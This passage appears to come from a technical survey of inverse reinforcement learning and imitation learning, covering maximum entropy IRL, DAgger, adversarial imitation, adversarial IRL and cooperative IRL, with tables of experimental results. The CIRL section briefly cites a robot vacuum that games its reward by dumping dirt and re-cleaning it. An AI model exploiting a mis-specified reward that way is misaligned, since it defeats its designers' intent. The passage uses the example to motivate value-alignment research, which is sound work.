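The probability of an action is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The average over chance outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the model gives the driver a probability of one half of gambling. Researchers call V a soft value because replacing the log of a sum of exponentials with an ordinary maximum turns the equations into value iteration, a standard algorithm for the forward problem.

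In the three-route example, the road to routes 1 and 2 has a soft value ln 2 higher than route 3, because it leads to two equally good routes instead of one. The driver therefore takes that road two times out of three, and each route again has a probability of one third. In an environment without randomness, assigning probabilities to actions by their soft values gives the same result as assigning probabilities to whole trajectories.

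Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They made five imperfect demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. They also learned a cost with causal entropy, and the optimal controller for that cost hovered better than the demonstrations, as the theory guarantees for quadratic costs. The simulation was linear, so the result did not show that the method would have spared Abbeel's team from choosing weights by hand.

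### The same likelihood as Rust's

Rust had already used the two equations for Q and V, with the two actions "keep" and "replace", to infer the costs of replacing bus engines. In his model, the log of a sum of exponentials is, apart from a constant, the expected value of the better option before Zurcher sees the month's shocks. Ziebart's derivation has no shocks and instead starts from an observer who assumes no more than the data require. Both derivations give the same choice probabilities, and so the same likelihood.

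In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021), Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues proved that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent when rewards are weighted sums of features. Both methods then have the same gradient, which is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones.

The equivalence had practical value because economists had been looking for faster ways to compute Rust's estimates since the early 1990s. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller noticed that the data already show roughly how often people choose each option in each state. One can use these conditional choice probabilities to calculate the value of future states without solving the forward problem for every trial reward. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira refined this method with the nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm, which repeats the calculation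 with improved probabilities and reaches Rust's answer if the first estimate is good enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017), by Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, had brought Hotz and Miller's idea into machine learning.

Sanghvi and colleagues measured the training time of each method in seconds.

| Problem | Maximum causal entropy | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Conditional choice probabilities |
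|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| 32 × 32 grid, four colours of object | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| 64 × 64 grid, four colours of object | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

With plenty of demonstrations, all three methods recovered similar rewards, so the fastest was the obvious choice. The slow method did better in a grid with few demonstrations and three informative features (path, obstacle and goal). A few trajectories are enough to show that the demonstrator avoids obstacles, but not how often the demonstrator chooses each action in every square, which the shortcuts require. When every state had its own feature, all the methods did badly until they had about 400 trajectories.

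The economist Colleen O'Briant applied the comparison to the older algorithms in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). O'Briant shows that a version of Ng and Russell's trajectory-based algorithm with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 can return only rewards of −1, 0 or 1, as the linear program did in the two-state example.

O'Briant also criticizes the source of the randomness. In the grid worlds of 2000 and 2004, the agent's random moves come from a "wind" unrelated to its preferences, so the data show which action is best but not which is second best or how much worse it is. With Rust's preference shocks, the agent chooses options of nearly equal value almost equally often and much worse ones rarely.

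In one experiment, O'Briant gave three groups of squares in a 5 × 5 grid the rewards 1, 0.95 and −1. The hard part was recognising that the second group was almost as good as the first. From 1,000 observations with preference shocks, Rust's method estimated the second group's reward at 0.94 on average, and Abbeel and Ng's projection method at 0.93. With wind instead, Rust's method estimated it at −0.87 and the projection method at 0.58. Rust's method assumes preference shocks, so its poor estimate was to be expected. O'Briant's adaptation of the projection method to preference shocks was up to 27 times faster than Rust's method, but this advantage disappeared in a grid with five rewards to estimate.

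The criticism applies to any demonstrator who never errs, and noise in the demonstrator's choices removes only some of the ambiguity about the reward. For example, adding the potential-based terms of 1999 to the reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

Work on the combined theory has continued. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes a formula for answering "what if?" questions like Rust's, such as how well an agent with the inferred reward would do if some of its actions were no longer available. The formula adds corrections, calculated from the recorded behaviour, to the fitted model's estimate.

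### Which forward problem is the method solving in reverse?

Maximum entropy IRL began as a way to choose a probability distribution, and it was not obvious what kind of agent would follow that distribution. Dvijotham and Todorov found such an agent in linearly solvable Markov decision processes, a class of problems Todorov had introduced a few years earlier.

An agent in such a problem does not pick from a list of actions. If it does nothing, the state changes according to its passive dynamics, p(x′ | x), as a pendulum swings under gravity. The agent may replace these probabilities with any others it likes, π(x′ | x), as long as it does not make an impossible transition possible. It pays a cost q(x) for being in each state, plus a control cost that grows with the difference between π and p. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If v(x) is the lowest expected future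 cost and z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the best behaviour is

π(x′ | x) ∝ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

For a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, z satisfies

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ over x′ of p(x′ | x) z(x′)

This equation is linear in z, which makes the forward problem much easier. When the agent behaves optimally, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its passive probability times exp(−total state cost). If all passive transitions are equally likely, this is the maximum entropy formula. The maximum entropy method therefore describes an agent that would wander at random if left alone and is penalised for every departure from wandering. This is a reasonable description of some grid worlds but a poor one of a pendulum or a walking robot, whose motion depends on gravity and momentum.

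The inverse problem becomes even easier, because it requires no search over policies. Suppose the passive dynamics of the two-state example are a coin toss, and the agent moves to B in 80 per cent of steps from either state. Then z(B) / z(A) = 4, and A costs ln 4 more than B, the same difference as between the two routes. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm, OptV, handles larger problems by fitting v to the observed transitions and then calculating q from a formula, without solving the forward problem.

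On a grid world, OptV gave the same result as maximum entropy IRL about 20 times faster. Its policies cost 6 per cent more than the optimum on the smallest grid but only 0.3 per cent more on the largest, even though the demonstrator was solving an ordinary Markov decision process. However, this speed requires knowing the passive dynamics and using features that describe long-term value instead of immediate cost. Sanghvi and colleagues also point out that the values OptV learns may not carry over to a new environment.

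### From chosen features to neural networks

All these methods worked best when a designer had already listed the relevant features and the reward was a weighted sum of them. Many rewards do not have that form. In a highway simulation from *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Koltun and Popović, 2011), the driver should go fast except near police cars. A weighted sum of "fast" and "near police" cannot express this, because speed is good in one situation and bad in the other. The paper replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits smooth curves and can learn to ignore irrelevant features. This method learned from human demonstrations to penalise speeding near the police, while the earlier methods tested in the paper did not.

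The next step was to compute the reward with a neural network, as Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner did in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The maximum entropy gradient compares how often the demonstrator visits each state with how often the model predicts it will, and the difference shows whether the state's reward should go up or down. Backpropagation, the usual method for training networks, can pass this signal to every weight in the network. With convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, the network could learn its own spatial features, as long as the environment was a regular grid.

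The forward problem was still an obstacle for robot arms, whose joint angles and speeds are continuous, because nobody can add up exp(reward) over all their possible motions. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoided this sum by approximating the reward near each demonstration. Each demonstration then only has to be better than small variations of the same motion. But the method still required a model of how the system moves, which a robot handling unfamiliar objects does not have.

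### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by letting the robot try things. They wrote the maximum entropy model with a cost c(τ), the negative of a reward, computed by a neural network:

P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

The normalising sum Z covers every possible trajectory, but a sample is enough to estimate it. If the robot generates M trajectories and q(τ) is the probability of generating each one, then

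Z ≈ (1/M) × Σ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the robot trying some trajectories more often than others. In the two-route example, if a sampler takes route 1 nine times out of ten, ten typical samples include nine of route 1, each with a weight of 1/0.9, and one of route 2, with a weight of 10. The average of the weighted values of exp(−c) is then exp(−c₁) + exp(−c₂), the true sum.

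In a space of robot motions, almost every random sample is a useless flail with a high cost that adds nothing to the sum. The best sampler would produce trajectories in proportion to exp(−c(τ)), but this is the distribution the algorithm is trying to learn. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the cost together:

1. The robot runs its current policy a few times and adds the results to the set of samples.
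2. The cost network lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, especially those that currently look cheap.
3. A reinforcement learning step improves the policy a little under the new cost, and the cycle repeats.

The algorithm takes only one small step towards solving the forward problem between updates of the cost. It uses simple local models of the robot's movement, fitted to the robot's own trials. The method gets its name because the policy guides the sampling towards motions that matter. Pitting a policy against a network trained to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's also led to adversarial imitation.

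A network with thousands of weights can fit 25 demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One penalizes costs that change abruptly during a motion. The other, used for tasks with a goal, penalizes costs that don't fall steadily as a demonstration proceeds.

Guided cost learning was compared with two earlier sampling methods on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The earlier methods drew all their samples from one fixed distribution, and giving them more samples generally did not help. Guided cost learning did better on the harder tasks.

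The main experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. A person moved its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had first tried a hand-written cost function for this, but it produced motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds into a cup it could locate only through its camera. The table shows success rates for relative entropy IRL, the better of the two earlier methods in simulation, and for guided cost learning. Guided cost learning has two results, one for the policy learned together with the cost function and one for a new policy trained afterwards on the finished cost function.

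| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Policy learned with the cost | New policy from the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple quadratic cost | 0% | 0% | – |

The pouring results show that the network was necessary. They also expose a weakness in the central argument for IRL, that a reward can be reused when circumstances change. The finished cost function for the dish rack was good enough to train new policies for other slots. For pouring, a new policy trained on the finished cost function succeeded only about a third of the time when the cup was moved. The robot did much better when it kept learning the cost function while practising with the cup in its new position.

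According to Finn and colleagues, the network learns what distinguishes good motions from bad ones only near the motions it has seen. They could not learn a cost directly from camera pixels, so they first trained a separate network to extract the positions of objects. For the hardest tasks, they suggested keeping the learned policy and discarding the cost function.

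## Is a learned reward better than copying actions?

If a robot keeps its policy and discards its cost function, behavioural cloning might have taught it the same thing with less work. Advocates of IRL say the extra work is worthwhile because a learner that knows the goal should be able to recover from its own mistakes and cope better when the environment changes. Engineers ran into the problem of recovering from mistakes before IRL was named, while training a neural network to steer a van.

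### Drifting off the road

The van was the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet at Carnegie Mellon University, and the network was ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so nobody had to demonstrate the driving. The network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus.

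Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a person's driving next, but foresaw a problem. Good drivers stay in the middle of the road, so their driving contains no examples of how to get back there. A network trained only on their driving would not learn how to recover from its first small error.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes Pomerleau's solution. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering from a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels. The program also made 14 shifted copies of each image, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course. It then adjusted the driver's steering to suit each copy.

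Training on long straight stretches also made the network worse at taking bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a varied stock of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, mostly those the network already handled best. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. It could also drive on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

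The shifted images worked because Pomerleau knew what a road looks like when the car is off to one side and which way to steer to return to the middle, so he was supplying part of the goal himself. For most tasks, the missing examples are harder to create.

### How fast mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this drift can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator meets. After its first mistake, the learner may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where ε no longer describes its error rate. At worst, it gets every remaining step wrong. There are T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. The extra cost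 is therefore at most

T × ε × T = T²ε

A learner that always recovers immediately from a mistake makes only about Tε mistakes. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.01, assuming that mistakes are independent until the learner reaches an unfamiliar situation.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the learner recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | The bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
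| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps for the learner that never recovers. At 100 steps the bound is uninformative, since no policy can get more than 100 steps wrong. Still, the 37 wrong steps in the third column are far more than one.

If the learned reward is higher in the middle of the road than at the edge, the learner can work out how to return from a position that appears in no demonstration, provided that it has a model of the van or can practise driving it. The question is whether it needs a reward to do this.

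### Asking the demonstrator

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell found that it does not, as long as the demonstrator is willing to answer questions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings, as in behavioural cloning.
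2. Let this policy perform the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a test.

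DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the demonstrator could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger finds a policy whose extra loss is at most about uTε′, where ε′ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on all the collected situations. If a driver can straighten the car within a second or two, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. ε′ may also be higher than ε, because one policy now has to handle the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to as well as those the demonstrator encounters.

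Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each screen image, and a linear controller learned to predict it from the image, reduced to 25 × 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

Training on more laps did not improve cloning, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and never included a recovery. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, which mixes many policies at random, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

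In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate the game's future, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. When the cloned policy was right against an obstacle, it had no example to follow, so Mario often stood still. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but the planner then labelled those situations and later policies learned to jump. The best version of DAgger travelled about 3,000 units on average in stages about 4,250 units long.

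The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. A wrong guess changes only a small part of what the learner sees next, so there was less drift to correct.

DAgger needs the demonstrator to be available throughout training and to say how to steer a kart while the learner is driving it badly. The learner also has to actually make its mistakes, which is more dangerous in a van than in a video game. But where these conditions are acceptable, compounding error is not a reason to choose IRL, because DAgger deals with it without learning a reward.

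### A classifier in place of the reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon of Stanford wanted a method that would recover from mistakes without further help from the demonstrator. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), they pointed out that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the actions they lead to, and asked why a learner meant to produce good actions should infer a reward at all.

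Ho and Ermon began by working out what a learner achieves when it infers a reward with maximum causal entropy IRL and then optimises it. They described the result using the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. This is a list of feature expectations with one feature for every combination of state and action. They proved that if nothing restricts the reward, the learner ends up with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure, so the reward is only a means of matching it.

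Matching the whole list is stricter than matching a few chosen features. For example, the occupancy measure counts switches between A and B, so the mixture of policies that satisfied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for the shuttling agent would not match. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so a learner that matches it perfectly has copied the demonstrator's policy.

Exact matching is impractical with a few recordings, since the learner would have to avoid every action that happens not to appear in them. Ho and Ermon therefore trained a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and used its score as the reward. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a classifier. Each round has three steps:

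1. The learner performs the task with its current policy.
2. The classifier, a neural network, adjusts its estimate of D(s, a), the probability that action a in state s came from the learner and not from the demonstrator.
3. The learner improves its policy a little by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as its reward.

In the two-state example, suppose the learner starts in A and chooses at random. The next table gives the occupancy measures and the reward that an ideal classifier would produce.

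| Action | Learner | Demonstrator | D | Reward, −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch in A | 2.75 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Stay in B | 2.25 | 9 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Switch in B | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Staying in B earns the most, and switching is the only action in A that earns anything, so the learner moves towards the demonstrator's policy. But once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the classifier can only guess which is which. D is then one half for both of the demonstrator's actions, so both earn the same reward, 0.69. The reward no longer favours B, although the policy still does.

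Ho and Ermon compared this method with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrations came from policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The scores below are averages, and higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
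| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (an arm) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations, adversarial imitation matched the demonstrator on the hopper, while cloning scored barely better than a random policy. Cloning had almost caught up by 25 demonstrations, but on the humanoid it was still far behind with 240 demonstrations. Cloning did better than adversarial imitation on the reacher, even after Ho and Ermon adjusted their method for that task.

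The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the adversarial learner also practises extensively, which cloning doesn't require. Four demonstrations of the hopper contain about 200 recorded actions, but the learner then practised for 25 million steps, and for 75 million on the humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that the demonstrators needed about as much practice to learn from the true reward. Their method needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, which is useful if demonstrations are hard to collect and a simulator is available.

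Practice may account for much of the advantage. Ho and Ermon also tested modern versions of Abbeel and Ng's method and of Syed and Schapire's, which had the same amount of practice but could use only weighted sums of fixed features as rewards. On the hopper with four demonstrations, the two methods scored 3,572 and 3,065, also far above cloning. On the ant, a four-legged robot, both did worse than a random policy, so a flexible reward matters too, at least on some tasks.

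### When cloning avoids the penalty

Cloning remains popular, which is odd if small errors grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra reopened the question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), where they proved that under certain conditions the length of the task makes no difference.

Two cloned policies can have the same error rate per step and lose very different amounts of reward. Suppose the task has 100 steps and both policies have an error rate of 0.01 per step. The first follows the demonstrator perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and gets every step wrong in the remaining run. The second makes its mistakes independently, so it makes at least one in 63 per cent of runs. If each step is worth up to 1, the first policy loses at most 1 on average, and the second could lose up to about 37, because its first mistake may spoil every later step. A bound on the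 loss that uses only the error rate per step has to allow for the larger figure.

Foster and colleagues count the runs in which the learner and the demonstrator disagree, instead of the steps. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is acting. A learner can therefore estimate this probability from recordings of the demonstrator, without accounting for drift. If R is the largest possible total reward, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most R times this probability.

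The number of demonstrations needed to make the probability small does not depend on T either. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the shortfall is at most a tenth of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, so this limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair.

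The result requires that:

- the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, so the learner is able to copy it exactly;
- the policy uses the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task does not give the learner more to learn;
- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation;
- training minimises the logarithmic loss, the negative log of the probability that the learner gives to the demonstrator's actions. Developers use the same loss when they train language models to predict text.

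Without these conditions, long tasks can again require many demonstrations. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the quadratic penalty returns when every step carries a reward, though DAgger can reduce it. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n, and a long task may again need on the order of T² demonstrations. This is a problem for the maximum entropy view, which treats people as noisy choosers. The penalty is smaller if no single action changes the total reward much.

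When the conditions do hold, asking the demonstrator questions gives no general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Every learner, including IRL and DAgger, falls short on it by an amount proportional to T/n, even if it can question the demonstrator at every step and knows the transition probabilities.

They also found special cases where asking the demonstrator questions helps a great deal. In one, the demonstrator's opening move is random and very hard to imitate, but a simple second move repairs any error. DAgger can get the opening wrong and learn the repair, while cloning has to learn the opening itself. In another, the demonstrator's action in a state it never visits would show which policy it is following. DAgger would miss that state too, but a learner that deliberately went there and asked would identify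 the policy at once. Foster and colleagues admit that these examples are somewhat contrived.

Their experiments varied the length of the tasks. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, they increased the length from 50 steps to 500 and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total stayed the same. The walker's shortfall hardly changed, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. The shortfall rose a little with length in a simple driving game, and more clearly when a small language model had to complete strings of brackets correctly. Longer strings are harder to complete, so the demonstrator's policy was more complicated, which the theory allows for.

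In each experiment, the learner had the same type of network as the demonstrator, so it could copy the demonstrator exactly if training went well. This is not guaranteed when the demonstrator is human. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice and that asking questions sometimes helps, but conclude that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

The earlier results are compatible with theirs. A linear controller given 475 pixels almost certainly could not reproduce a person's driving in Super Tux Kart, and the Mario learner had to imitate a planner that could simulate the future. Both probably violate the first condition. The hopper is different because cloning eventually did well there, and it struggled because it had only four demonstrations. A bound that is independent of T can still be very large when n is small and the candidates are all the policies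 a neural network can represent. Practice in the environment can make up for missing demonstrations, which is a stronger argument for adversarial imitation than the length of the task.

### Rewards that survive a change

The methods above don't help if the environment changes after training. A policy that copies a four-legged robot is of little use to a robot with two disabled legs. The classifier's score from adversarial imitation can't be used to train a new policy, because it ends up the same for everything the demonstrator does. Fu, Luo and Levine redesigned the classifier in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) so that a usable reward remains.

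Their method, adversarial IRL, gives the classifier a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ]

Here D is the probability that the action came from the demonstrator, the opposite of Ho and Ermon's convention. The learner's policy, π, is known, so training only has to find f. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half, so exp f(s, a) equals π(a | s), and f is the log of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a. In the maximum entropy model, this is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives.

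The advantage works as a reward in the original environment, but its value for each action depends on where that action led in that environment. The shaped reward in the two-state example was an advantage, so it failed after someone rewired the controls.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward, g, may depend only on the state, while h has the form of a shaping potential and captures the effects of planning ahead. In the two-state example, f has to be −0.9 for staying in A, 0 for switching to B, 0 for staying in B and −0.9 for switching back. One solution is the original reward, g = 0 in A and 1 in B, with the original values, h = 9 in A and 10 in B. Every other solution adds a constant to g and a constant to h, so g is always 1 higher in B than in A. An agent that keeps g and discards h will therefore learn to go to B, whichever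 action leads there.

Fu and colleagues proved that a learned reward leads to the right behaviour under any new dynamics if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the original environment satisfies a condition they call decomposability, and the demonstrator is optimal in the maximum entropy sense. They also proved that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right behaviour under every possible dynamics.

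Decomposability is a condition on which states can follow which. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step, and the condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states. It fails for an agent on a chessboard that has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. The agent lands on a black square every other step whatever it does, so its behaviour cannot reveal whether it likes black squares. That preference would matter if a later version of the game allowed the agent to stand still. Letting it stand still in the original environment would remove the problem.

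Fu and colleagues tested whether a reward learned in one environment could be used to train a new policy after the environment changed. On small random problems with 16 states, a reward that depended only on the state matched the true one up to a constant, and the policy trained on it was optimal after the change. When they let the reward depend on actions too, the new policy was only slightly better than choosing at random.

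They then tried two continuous tasks. In one, a maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right around it afterwards. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With rewards that depended on actions, the agent took the old route, which was now blocked.

In the other task, an ant-like robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the learned state-only reward, the robot learned a new gait, in which it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward. A policy copied by adversarial imitation scored −59 and did not move forwards.

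This is good evidence that a learned reward can contain something that a copied policy lacks. But the paper describes the resulting behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal", which is generous for the ant, since it scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. The method also still requires training a new policy in the changed environment, though it needs no new demonstrations. The demonstrators were again trained policies rather than people.

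Restricting the reward to states can also worsen imitation. On tasks where the environment did not change, adversarial IRL performed about as well as Ho and Ermon's method when its reward could depend on actions. With a state-only reward, its score on the half-cheetah task dropped from 1,840 to 892, below the 988 of a random policy. A state-only reward cannot represent preferences about how to reach a state, such as a dislike of effort.

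The 2016 pouring-robot experiment had already shown that a reward learned near the demonstrations may be unreliable elsewhere, and removing the effects of the old dynamics does not fix this problem. *oIRL* (2020) extends adversarial IRL to tasks with several stages. It still describes learned rewards as "generally heavily entangled" with the environment's dynamics, but credits adversarial methods with some success in reducing the entanglement.

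The best method therefore depends on what the designer has available and on what will change later.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Many demonstrations, no safe way to practise, and little change expected | Behavioural cloning |
| A demonstrator who can correct the learner during training | DAgger |
| Few demonstrations, but cheap practice in the same environment | Adversarial imitation |
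| Dynamics that will change, a goal that depends only on the state, and a chance to practise again | Adversarial IRL |

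## Inferring human values from behaviour, 2014 to 2026

In the robot experiments, the researchers already knew the goal, such as making an ant run or filling a cup with almonds. From 2014, Russell argued that machines should learn objectives that nobody can write down, so that powerful machines could find out what people want instead of pursuing a goal their designers had got wrong.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really desire. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a seemingly reasonable reward for cleaning up dirt. The best policy for that reward is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

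Russell, one of the paper's four authors, calls the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, he describes an alternative in which "the machine knows that it doesn't know what we want" and has to infer it from what people do. In 2016 he co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, which helped fund the 2016 paper.

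### A game in which one player knows the goal

Ordinary IRL doesn't quite fit this purpose. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a reward for drinking coffee, but the robot shouldn't drink coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot's objective to maximise the person's reward, which the robot doesn't know at first.

A harder problem is that IRL assumes the person acts as if no robot were watching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would show both, but IRL would treat these extra steps as part of the best way to make coffee.

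Cooperative IRL, or CIRL, treats the situation as a game between a person, H, and a robot, R. It consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which depend on both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible values for θ, which describes what the person wants;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ), which both players know;
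- a discount factor γ.

At the start, the person learns the value of θ and the robot does not. Both players then see the state and each other's actions at every step. The best pair of policies maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ]

Because the players share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, without any extra reward for doing so. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar problem in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no reason to teach.

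Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

A person who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it instead sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The table shows what happens when θ is 0.49.

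| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on the first move to gain 4.10 on the second. For θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit for making one of each is 51/92, or about 0.55. A robot that knows about this strategy still responds in the same way, so neither player has a reason to change.

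The example proves that acting optimally in isolation is not always the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects the person to act that way. But teaching helps only slightly in this game, raising the total from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ, because most people prefer one item strongly enough for their ordinary choice to be informative.

Teaching matters more when there is more to learn. In a simulated grid, a person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then used maximum entropy IRL to act alone from a random position. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator instead chose the trajectory τ that maximised

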